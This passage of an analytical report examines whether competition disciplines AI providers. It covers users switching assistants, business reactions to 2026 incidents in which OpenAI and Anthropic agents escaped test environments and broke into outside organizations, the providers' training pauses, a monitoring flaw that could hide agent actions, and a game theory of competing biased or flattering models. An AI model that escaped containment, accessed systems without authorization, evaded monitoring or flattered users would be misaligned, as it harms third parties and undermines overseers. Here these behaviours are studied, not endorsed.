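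A tool for importing memories also makes the next switch easier. Someone who has moved their saved memories to Claude knows how to move them to another provider, as long as they can export them from Claude. If providers compete by making it easier to switch from their rivals, each may end up with customers who are less tied to it.

Habit is harder to transfer. *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (PYMNTS, 2026) surveyed 840 Americans who had used a dedicated AI service and found that 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot. It concluded that most people seem to start with one service and stay with it. The numbers support this only weakly, because the three shares add up to 161%, so at least three respondents in ten must have used two or more. Zou found that four in five had tried a second assistant. Most people have evidently tried a rival, and the harder step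 is changing which assistant they use by default.

Many avoid that step by adding a service and keeping the ones they have, so Anthropic can gain customers without OpenAI losing any. Kirby Plessas, another of WKNO's interviewees, paid $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together and expected to subscribe to Claude within a year.

### Why people change assistants

ChatGPT's largest loss of market share came before the Pentagon deal. According to a venture investor's column in Mint, its share of the chatbot market fell from over 86% in 2024 to about 64.5% by early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5% within a year. (The 79% in McCarthy's study refers to mobile apps.) The columnist attributes Gemini's rise to the release of Gemini 3 and to Google's placing the assistant inside Android and its office software. Some of those users hardly made a choice, because Google is replacing its old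 phone assistant with Gemini and people can start using it by pressing the same button as before.

People leave a provider for better models or more convenience, and also because of price and usage limits. Egan and colleagues describe consumers as highly sensitive to price. Pam Dean, who now pays for both ChatGPT and Claude, told WKNO that the free version had cut her off in the middle of a task.

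People put a value on some kinds of company conduct. Zou asked respondents to choose between invented plans that differed in price and data handling. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. They named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more than any other factor. The plans were hypothetical and did not differ in quality or honesty, so the experiment cannot show what people would pay for an assistant that flatters them less. It does suggest that people respond to conduct that affects them personally when a plan spells it out.

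The Pentagon dispute gave users a different kind of reason to switch, and the similarity of the products probably helped them act on it. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 survey of technology enthusiasts, found that users reported about the same satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. When a rival is about as good, people lose little by switching on principle or by switching back later.

Anthropic's stand had not made it especially trusted among people who knew it only by name. In Zou's survey three months later, 41% of these people placed Claude among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. The people Anthropic impressed most may have become users by then, which would have excluded them from that comparison. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% placed Claude higher.

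The fourth of the six conditions for market discipline, that switching is easy, holds better than talk of lock-in suggests, at least for people who pay for their own subscriptions. But most of them usually switch for a better, cheaper or more convenient product, which a provider can offer without fixing the problem that drove others away. OpenAI's recovery in July followed a set of new models, and the company could try the same thing if people left over sycophancy.

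## Customers' response to the agent break-ins of 2026

The people who left ChatGPT in March 2026 objected to OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon. By the end of July, customers of both OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to object to the models themselves, which had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The models were working as agents, which use software tools to carry out long series of steps with little human direction. Businesses were buying agents to work inside their own systems, so they had good reason to care whether a provider could control its agents.

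### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they had escaped from the test environment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. OpenAI later attributed most of the attack to a research model it used only internally.

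After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23. It identified three break-ins the next day, then told the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The first break-in dated from April, so Anthropic had apparently missed it for about three months. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies using agents, counted six affected test runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that all three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

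Agents from Meta and Google also entered outside systems without authorization in 2026, so customers who wanted a large provider without such an incident had few choices. Providers that hire the same testing contractor can share its weaknesses, even if their models differ.

By September 26, OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI said that some models had used internet access in unintended ways, so not every case was a break-in. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case so far, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

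A customer using ChatGPT or Claude could have seen almost none of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical report, that even OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13. Customers learned about the problem because a victim caught the intruder and the providers then published their findings.

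### Most business buyers stayed

No company is publicly known to have cancelled a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic because of the break-ins. The best monthly evidence comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills for American businesses and counts how many of them pay each AI provider. The table uses Ramp's research letters from June to November, beginning with *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (Ramp Economics Lab, 2026) and ending with *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The August figures are September's figures minus September's changes.

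| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic | News during the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins |
| August | about 39.5% | about 43.5% | OpenAI announces a training pause and publishes its report |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | OpenAI pauses training again |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | News spreads that OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations |

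OpenAI's share of a sample of about 85,000 businesses fell by about 0.2 percentage points in August, the first full month after its disclosure. That is a net loss of around 170 businesses. Its share rose by about five times as much in September, the month it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's share grew over the whole period despite its own break-ins.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed the changes to quality and price. In August he wrote that developers were increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic's Fable 5 a disappointment, citing its price and its data retention requirements. Anthropic had drawn some anger by telling Fable 5's users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. The reasons given for Fable 5's weak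 sales therefore include a rule about customers' own data but not the intrusions into other people's systems.

SpaceXAI made the largest gain in October, when the share of businesses paying it rose from about 4% to 6.3%, nine months after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images. Kharazian attributes the gain to its coding tools and a popular agent.

These percentages would miss many customer responses, because Ramp counts a business as a customer if it makes any payment during the month. A company that moved 90% of its work from OpenAI to Anthropic would still count as a customer of both. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two companies' revenue, so cutbacks by a few hundred heavy buyers could reduce revenue more than cutbacks by thousands of small ones. Ramp's sample also leans toward technology firms and leaves out many large companies that manage their spending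 through other services.

Spending stalled after the disclosures. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that businesses on Ramp spent 42% more on tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, in July than in June, but that spending then grew only 1.5% across August and September. The slowdown need not have been a protest, because businesses were still using more tokens and paying less for each. If prices fall by 21%, as they did in one month that autumn, usage has to rise by 27% to keep spending level. Anthropic's 13% drop in September is harder to explain by prices alone, but it came two months after the disclosure, and Ramp does not connect the two.

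Long contracts do not explain why customers stayed either. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that customers usually had the stronger negotiating position and that contracts were not very restrictive, though this is based on businesses' own accounts rather than a systematic survey. Heavy buyers already used several providers, and some could run open models through platforms that offer hundreds of them. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, but 96.4% of those businesses also used OpenAI, Anthropic or both, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

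### What buyers asked for

A business worried about agents can restrict what they are allowed to do without changing providers. It can also seek protection by contract. Mondaq's legal article *When AI Becomes The Hacker* advises companies to renegotiate their agreements with AI vendors to cover testing, containment, ways to shut an agent down, and compensation if it causes damage. Hirschman called this "voice", meaning that customers press a provider to change instead of leaving, and a large customer can get its demands written into the contract. These contracts are private, so we don't know how many companies have obtained such terms.

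Surveys found plenty of concern about agents, but they asked about the buyer's own controls and not about the choice of provider.

- In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Equally many wanted faster authorization of AI projects, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).
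- IBM commissioned a September survey of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their leadership in the past year, and 40% of those had changed their AI policy in response, Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* reports. That is about a third of all respondents.
- Of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, 31% had seen an agent break a company policy in a way that affected the business or a customer, according to TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, sponsored the survey.

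IBM also sells AI products and consulting, so it benefits when executives worry about governance. A chief information officer who says an agent went rogue may be describing a badly configured tool that their own company built. Switching model providers might not help in that case.

Businesses may also supervise agents more closely than they report. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review. But Ramp found that only 6.3% of weekly token use fell on Sundays in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Sunday's share of token use would be far higher if agents were working alone around the clock. It had been 9.8% at the end of 2025, but Ramp's economists do not attribute the fall to safety concerns.

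Customers also had reason to think the break-ins did not concern them. Anthropic ran its tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse of its public models, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards too. A bank could reasonably conclude that the agent it had bought would behave differently. The break-ins harmed organizations outside the transaction between provider and customer, which the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Mondaq's article, called "a classic externality".

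Hugging Face, the best-known victim, had little commercial power over OpenAI. It asked for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27. Later in 2026, OpenAI was earning roughly $50 billion a year, or $100 million about every 18 hours.

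### Revenue kept rising

OpenAI said that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that the portion from businesses doubled. The company is private and was seeking investors at the time, and no outsider has published an audit of these figures. Leaked figures are even less reliable, since press reports based on unnamed sources had put its annualized revenue about $20 billion above the later figure of $50 billion.

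Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from the filing for its public share sale, in which false statements carry legal penalties, although such interim results are usually unaudited. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and about $33 billion for the first nine months. It therefore brought in more in the third quarter than in the previous two combined, even though it disclosed its break-ins at the end of July.

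A company's revenue can rise even as customers leave in protest. For example, if customers who account for 5% of revenue leave over a scandal and the rest spend 70% more, total revenue still rises by 61.5%. Detecting the loss would require an estimate of what the company would have earned without the scandal, and no such estimate exists for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some customers were probably concerned about the break-ins but stayed anyway. A cautious buyer who left OpenAI for Anthropic in the last week of July would have read about Anthropic's own break-ins a few days later. Others may have accepted the providers' promises to fix the problem, or kept the service and reduced their agents' permissions. These possibilities don't prove that customers cared much, but in revenue figures, customers who stayed despite their concerns look the same as those who had none.

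OpenAI found it harder to attract investors. In late November it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic, and that alone gave investors reason for doubt. But Altman had also postponed OpenAI's public share sale, expected in 2026, while the company dealt with its safety problems, according to Al Bayan's *«وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في «أوبن إيه آي» يعطلون أنظمة مراقبتهم*, which relays the *Financial Times*. If safety was his main reason, the incidents delayed OpenAI's access to public investors, though they caused no visible loss of customers.

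### What came before each correction

Both companies made expensive changes, and they made them quickly.

| Correction | What came just before |
|---|---|
| July 23: Anthropic stops all cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, then signs of unauthorized internet access in Anthropic's own records |
| August: OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking |
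| August: Anthropic reports pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its review of the three break-ins |
| September 20: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model uses a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| Late September: OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

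Customers do not appear in the right-hand column. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited the growing risk of developing and testing capable models internally as its reason. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI accepted these costs and delays while its share of business customers was nearly flat, so it was not reacting to a visible loss of share, though it could have been trying to prevent one.

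OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely case of market discipline. A model that exceeds its instructions in a test may do the same in a customer's accounting system, where the customer will notice and mind. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even if it cared nothing for third parties. In the July attack, by contrast, the victim was not the buyer. But OpenAI's own tests found the fault, and there is no record of a customer asking for the delay.

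During the 11-day September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses, and they found previously unknown software flaws, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. Training resumed on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

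There was legal pressure from the start, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was. The law was unclear. Mondaq's lawyers point out that the main US computer crime statute requires intent, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had, and that a negligence claim might fit better. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On September 30 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

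By then, Anthropic had stopped its evaluations and OpenAI had paused training twice. The commission's investigation may have had an influence earlier, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But given the timing, publicity and the companies' own alarm are likelier causes of the July and August corrections than customers or regulators. One company affected another most directly when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for break-ins it had missed since April.

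### Whether competition discourages caution

A pause hurts the company that makes it and may help competitors that continue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. On this argument, customers who want the most capable model punish a provider for being careful, so competition makes misbehavior more likely.

Anthropic had changed its policy along these lines five months before it disclosed its break-ins. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as models become more capable, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can defend this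 on the grounds that pausing might only give the lead to a less careful company. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Two providers can both want a pause and still not make one. Suppose, in an invented example, that a long pause would save each provider $3 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. A provider that pauses alone loses $4 billion of business to its rival, which leaves it $1 billion worse off than if neither had paused. If both pause, each loses only $1 billion in delayed sales and ends up $2 billion better off. But a provider that carries on while its rival pauses gains $4 billion. Each provider therefore does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused than if neither did.

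Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordination in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. In the example, coordination helps only if each provider can verify that the other has paused, which embedded evaluators could check. Coordination also has a downside for customers, because companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less, and they could use safety as an excuse to keep prices up.

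Rivalry can also spread precautions. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Otherwise, a business buyer comparing the two companies would have seen that only Anthropic offered this safeguard. This is how market discipline should work, though Altman was answering a public challenge from a rival, and no customers are known to have asked for the evaluators. He also matched the cheapest of Amodei's three proposals, since an embedded evaluator costs far less than months of delay.

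OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim that competition rules out caution. OpenAI slowed down twice and shelved a model without waiting for a rival to agree, and its share of business customers on Ramp was higher in October than in July. In terms of the example, a short pause may drive away so little business that a provider gains by pausing alone. But the pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, and OpenAI released a new flagship between them, so they provide little evidence about whether it would have accepted a six-month delay while Anthropic and Google carried on.

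Embedded evaluators could also help customers if they are allowed to publish their findings. A cautious buyer could then compare how well OpenAI and Anthropic contain their agents. In July, such a buyer had only the companies' own disclosures, made nine days apart.

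## A theory of competition among misaligned providers

Competition among AI providers might protect customers even if no provider is trustworthy, as long as the companies want different things. A drug company's medical model may steer doctors toward that company's pills, but a rival drug company has a reason to offer a model that steers them elsewhere. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when such competition serves a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned adviser, one that wants exactly what the user wants.

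### When biases cancel

The theory gives the user and every provider a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for them. An outcome consists of the user's action, *a*, and the state of the world, *y*, which she does not know. For a doctor, *a* might be the drug she prescribes and *y* the patient's illness. If *u* is the user's utility and U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of *k* providers, the main condition is:

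|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every *a* and *y*

The weights w₁ to wₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1, *c* is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In words, some weighted mix of what the providers want, shifted up or down by a fixed amount, comes within ε of what the user wants. The mix only has to exist, so nobody has to calculate the weights or consult the models in those proportions.

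The constant *c* removes any bias that favors all actions equally. Suppose three drug companies each want the best treatment for the patient, but each adds a bonus of 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. In an equal mix of the three, every drug gets a bonus of 0.1, and setting *c* to −0.1 removes it. The error is then zero, although every company is biased. If one of the three has no model on the market, its drug gets no bonus and the biases no longer cancel.

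The same arithmetic applies to flattery. In another invented example, a user asks about her business plan, and each answer stands for the decision it would lead her to make.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Provider A | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Provider B | 0.8 | 0 |
| Provider C | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the market consists of A and B, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 recover the user's values exactly. The candid answer gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the flattering one gets 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

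If C replaces B, flattery scores higher than candor in every mix with a positive weight, and adding a constant cannot change that order. The theory also allows weights that add up to less than 1, and the best fit here gives both providers a weight of zero. That leaves a constant of 0.6, which is 0.2 too low for candor and 0.2 too high for flattery. If the weights must add up to 1, the smallest possible error is 0.25. Competition can do much less about a bias that most real assistants share, because shared biases do not cancel as opposed ones do.

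Biases can also cancel by chance if each provider's goals deviate from the user's in an independent random direction. Collina and colleagues prove that an equal mix of *k* such providers meets the condition with probability at least 1 − δ when *k* is greater than (ln(2mn) − ln δ) / 2ε², where *m* is the number of actions and *n* the number of states. With ten actions, ten states, an error (ε) of 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula requires 415 providers. Fewer might be enough, because the formula covers the worst case, but the market has only a handful of large providers.

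### Why a rival undercuts a provider that withholds information

In the theory, each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model responds to anything the user might write. The user then learns the rules, talks to one or more models, and acts on what she has learned. A provider's payoff depends on her action, even if she followed a rival's advice. A drug company, for instance, profits from a prescription for its drug no matter whose model suggested it.

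The guarantees apply to Nash equilibria, in which no provider could gain by changing only its own rule. Suppose that A and B both flatter, and that the user consults only one of them, A. She gets 0.4, A gets 1.0 and B gets nothing. If B becomes candid, she moves to B, whose payoff rises to 0.8, so mutual flattery is not an equilibrium. A would gain if she returned, but flattery gives her no reason to. But if A's rival is C, C gets 0.9 while both flatter and only 0.8 if it becomes candid, so neither provider changes and the user stays at 0.4.

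The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user gets over 2ε less utility than a perfectly aligned adviser could give her. Any provider could then win her by adopting that adviser's rule. Since none does, each provider's utility must be at least as high in the equilibrium as under that rule, and the same is true of every weighted average of the providers' utilities. One of those averages stays within ε of the user's utility, so she can be at most 2ε worse off in the equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption.

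With A and C, ε is 0.2, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.4. The whole difference between candor and flattery is also 0.4, so the guarantee is worthless here.

Providers must also take their rivals into account. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who believes that a defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defense attorney an acquittal, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A report of innocence is then right half the time, which is enough to persuade the judge if she acquits when the odds are even. She decides correctly in two cases out of three, the same as if she convicted everyone.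 A prosecutor who anticipates the defense does better by exposing the guilty, and the judge then learns the truth.

### Three guarantees

The paper proves three main results, which differ in how the user behaves. All of them require the weighted-sum condition.

| What the user does | What else must hold | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to every model and makes the best use of them | A perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action | 2ε |
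| Talks to every model, reports her estimates honestly and chooses imperfectly | Her information and the models' information are substitutes | 2ε, plus the cost of estimation errors and imperfect choices |
| Evaluates the models and uses only the best one | Nothing further | 2ε |

In the top row, her best action is the one she would choose if she had all the models' information as well as her own. A perfectly aligned model could lead her to that action if, for example, the conversation allowed the model to reveal all its information.

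The middle result relaxes this by requiring only that a perfectly aligned model give the user a good estimate of each action's value. She then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value), where a higher λ means more reliable choices. At λ = 10, she would choose an action with an estimated value of 0.8 over one with 0.4 about 98% of the time. The assumption that information is a substitute means that having one party's information makes the other's less useful, as when a doctor and a model have both seen blurry images of the same tumor. This assumption fails if each party holds half of the combination to a safe.

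This second guarantee is of little practical use. For a choice between two actions, the paper's formulas require about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure an estimation error below 0.1 with 90% probability. Real conversations might reach that accuracy far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The third result is the most relevant to market discipline because it describes a business that tries several providers and signs a contract with one. Its benchmark is more modest, since the business does nearly as well as it would with a perfectly aligned model under the same limits on conversation but may still not make the best decision.

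### Tests on moral judgments, films and surveys

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models can match a user better than any single model. On ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate 1,000 cases as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's utility. They represented the providers by giving the same model 100 rewordings of that instruction. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the user's utility was the average human rating, and 100 differently worded prompts again represented the providers. They fitted the mix's weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

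The best mix of the 100 cut the mean squared error by about 52% on ETHICS and 75% on MovieLens, compared with the best single provider. The typical error fell by less, about 31% and 50%, because squaring makes the gain look larger. On MovieLens, an equal mix did worse than the best single provider, so the choice of weights mattered. The results were similar when the providers had more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

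A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to survey questions from Americans and from nine language models. For randomly chosen respondents, a weighted mix of the models again came closer to the person's opinions than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that a mix can be better aligned than its parts, but they are far from a test of the AI market. One hundred rewordings of a prompt are much less independent than 100 companies, and a model's assessment of a film does not show what its provider wants customers to do. The theorems also depend on the largest error over all actions and states, but the tests measured average error.

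The researchers then simulated the game in which the user picks one provider. They used two invented tables of utilities and one built from MovieLens, in which each provider represented the fans of one film genre. Each of the five or six providers started with the rule it would choose as a monopolist. The providers took turns offering the user a better rule whenever doing so also benefited them, until none had reason to change. The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium for the user.

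Even there she did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. Adding a second provider to a monopoly brought a significant gain in most cases. But the simulated providers were rows of numbers with exactly calculated responses, so the simulation checks the mathematics and offers little evidence about real companies.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and acknowledge that it assumes the user draws correct conclusions from what she is told. The third result also assumes that she knows how much each model would benefit her on average. A software company testing code can learn this far more easily than someone asking about a quarrel.

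The guarantee can work against a user who misjudges what an answer is worth to her. Suppose that in the market of A and B, she believes flattery is worth 0.85 to her when it is really worth 0.4. Weights of 0.85 on A and 0.15 on B match her mistaken values exactly, so the theorem applies to what she believes is good for her. Under competition she gets A's flattery, because B's candid answer looks worse to her.

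This is a realistic mistake, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted agreeable chatbots more. The user in the theory also knows which models praise every plan and ignores them, so empty praise doesn't influence her.

Providers must also keep behaving as they did when the user evaluated them. Because training is expensive and a released model's weights stay fixed, Collina and colleagues treat a release as a commitment. But a provider can change a released model's behavior overnight, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt. If A could be candid while the user evaluated it and flatter her afterward, it might win her and still get its payoff of 1.0, so she would have to keep testing it. Collina and colleagues accept that models that change over time may need a different theory, in which advisers are not bound to a rule.

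Equilibrium is itself a strong assumption, because the game is too complex for anyone to solve in practice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) found that models do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies even in simpler games. In its game, a single adviser wants the listener to choose a slightly different action from the one that suits the listener best, and the equilibrium is for the adviser to be vague. Reasoning models correctly identified both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 checks, yet never adopted the equilibrium unprompted. Given a description of the equilibrium, they sent less informative messages in 30 of 32 comparisons. Their departure from equilibrium therefore helped the listener, but such departures may not help in a competitive market.

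In one respect, competition is less effective in the theory than in ordinary business, because a provider the user doesn't choose still benefits if she does what it wants. OpenAI, by contrast, earns nothing when someone follows Claude's advice. Suppose that A and C got a payoff only when the user chose them. If she were using a flattering A, C would get nothing, and it could win her over and gain 0.8 by becoming candid. Competition for customers could then correct even a fault that all the providers prefer, as long as customers recognized the better answer. GPT-4o's history suggests that recognizing it is the harder part, since users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering version.

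The guarantees cover only the user. If a user wants Grok to undress a stranger in a photograph, an adviser perfectly aligned with that user would do it, so competition that works as the theory describes would not protect the stranger.

### Many users with different aims

A provider's model usually serves people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users, each of whom evaluates the models and picks one. In this setting, a provider cares about what all the users do.

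The extended condition has two parts. First, a provider's utility must split into a separate piece for each user, so that what it wants from one user doesn't depend on what other users do. Second, for each user, some combination of the providers' pieces for her, with non-negative weights, must come close to her own utility. Only some of the providers need to meet the condition, and others can enter the market without weakening the guarantee.

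If providers can give each user a personalized model, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the qualifying providers share. But all users can end up with almost nothing under the same condition if each provider must offer everyone the same model.

The paper proves this with a game, which we describe here using example numbers. Two users try to guess a number from 1 to 10 that both providers know. A right guess is worth 0.8 to a user, a wrong guess nothing, and declining to guess 0.1. A random guess is worth only 0.08 on average, so uninformed users decline. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses right and 2/3 if user 2 declines, and provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

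With uniform models, a provider that reveals the number informs both users, and its payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Both providers therefore stay silent, and each user gets 0.1. With personalized models, provider 1 tells only user 1 and provider 2 tells only user 2. Each user then gets 0.8, and each provider gets 1/3, half of what it would get if both stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to an economic result in which companies that can set a separate price for each customer lose their profits to competition.

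Chatbots that remember their users resemble the personalized models, while open models that anyone can download and models accessed anonymously through an API resemble the uniform ones. Uniform models can still serve everyone under a stricter condition, in which each provider's utility is roughly a non-negative mix of the users' own utilities. This condition is sufficient if, for example, the models can also reveal all their information. But a new user with different aims can undo this protection by giving a provider a reason to withhold information from everybody. With personalized models, existing users keep their guarantees when a new user arrives.

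Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of more models came closer to each group's opinions, but some groups, including very conservative Americans, remained harder to match. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger for the stricter condition than for the other. As before, these were average errors, so the error on some questions could still be large even when the average was small.

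The case for personalization again depends on users judging their own models correctly. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery by comparing screenshots, but they would learn less from such comparisons if the model flattered each of them differently.

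## Whether rival models share the same faults

In Collina and colleagues' theory, competition protects the user when the providers' biases offset one another. A customer who leaves an assistant over a fault only needs a rival without that fault. Researchers have looked for differences in models' faults by counting how often models give the same wrong answer and by running the same behavior tests on several companies' models. They call it a monoculture when nominally different models behave so alike that they fail together, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

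### Why rivals might err alike

Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a mistake or slant common on the public internet is likely to reach all the models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on the features of 300 writing systems, such as whether the signs stand for sounds and in which direction people write them. After allowing for how common each feature is, it found that all four models leaned the same way on the same features. The correlation between two models' false attributions of features to scripts averaged 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shared training text would explain this, but other similarities between the models could too.

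Some of these biases may have come from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' forecasts with those of human forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus. Before ChatGPT existed, the humans made errors in much the same subject areas as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five subject areas and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

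Training on people's preferences could also make different companies' models more alike, because their raters probably like similar answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after this kind of training, measuring how strongly each model's errors correlated across repeated runs. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller version of Tulu 3 and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Preference training therefore made a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, but the experiment does not show that such training at two companies makes their models more like each other.

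Evidence for the other suspected causes is circumstantial. AI companies buy ratings and tests from outside firms such as Surge AI and Irregular, and a contractor that works for several AI companies could pass the same gaps to each. The companies seldom disclose who rated what, so outsiders cannot measure the effect.

A model trained on a rival's answers would also copy some of its mistakes. Anthropic has given Fable 5 a classifier against such copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. Copying, a common base model or an error in the records could explain the match.

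Companies also compete on the same benchmarks. For example, OpenAI and Google competed for the top of LM Arena, which gave both a reason to train their models toward the tastes of that site's visitors.

### How often models make the same mistake

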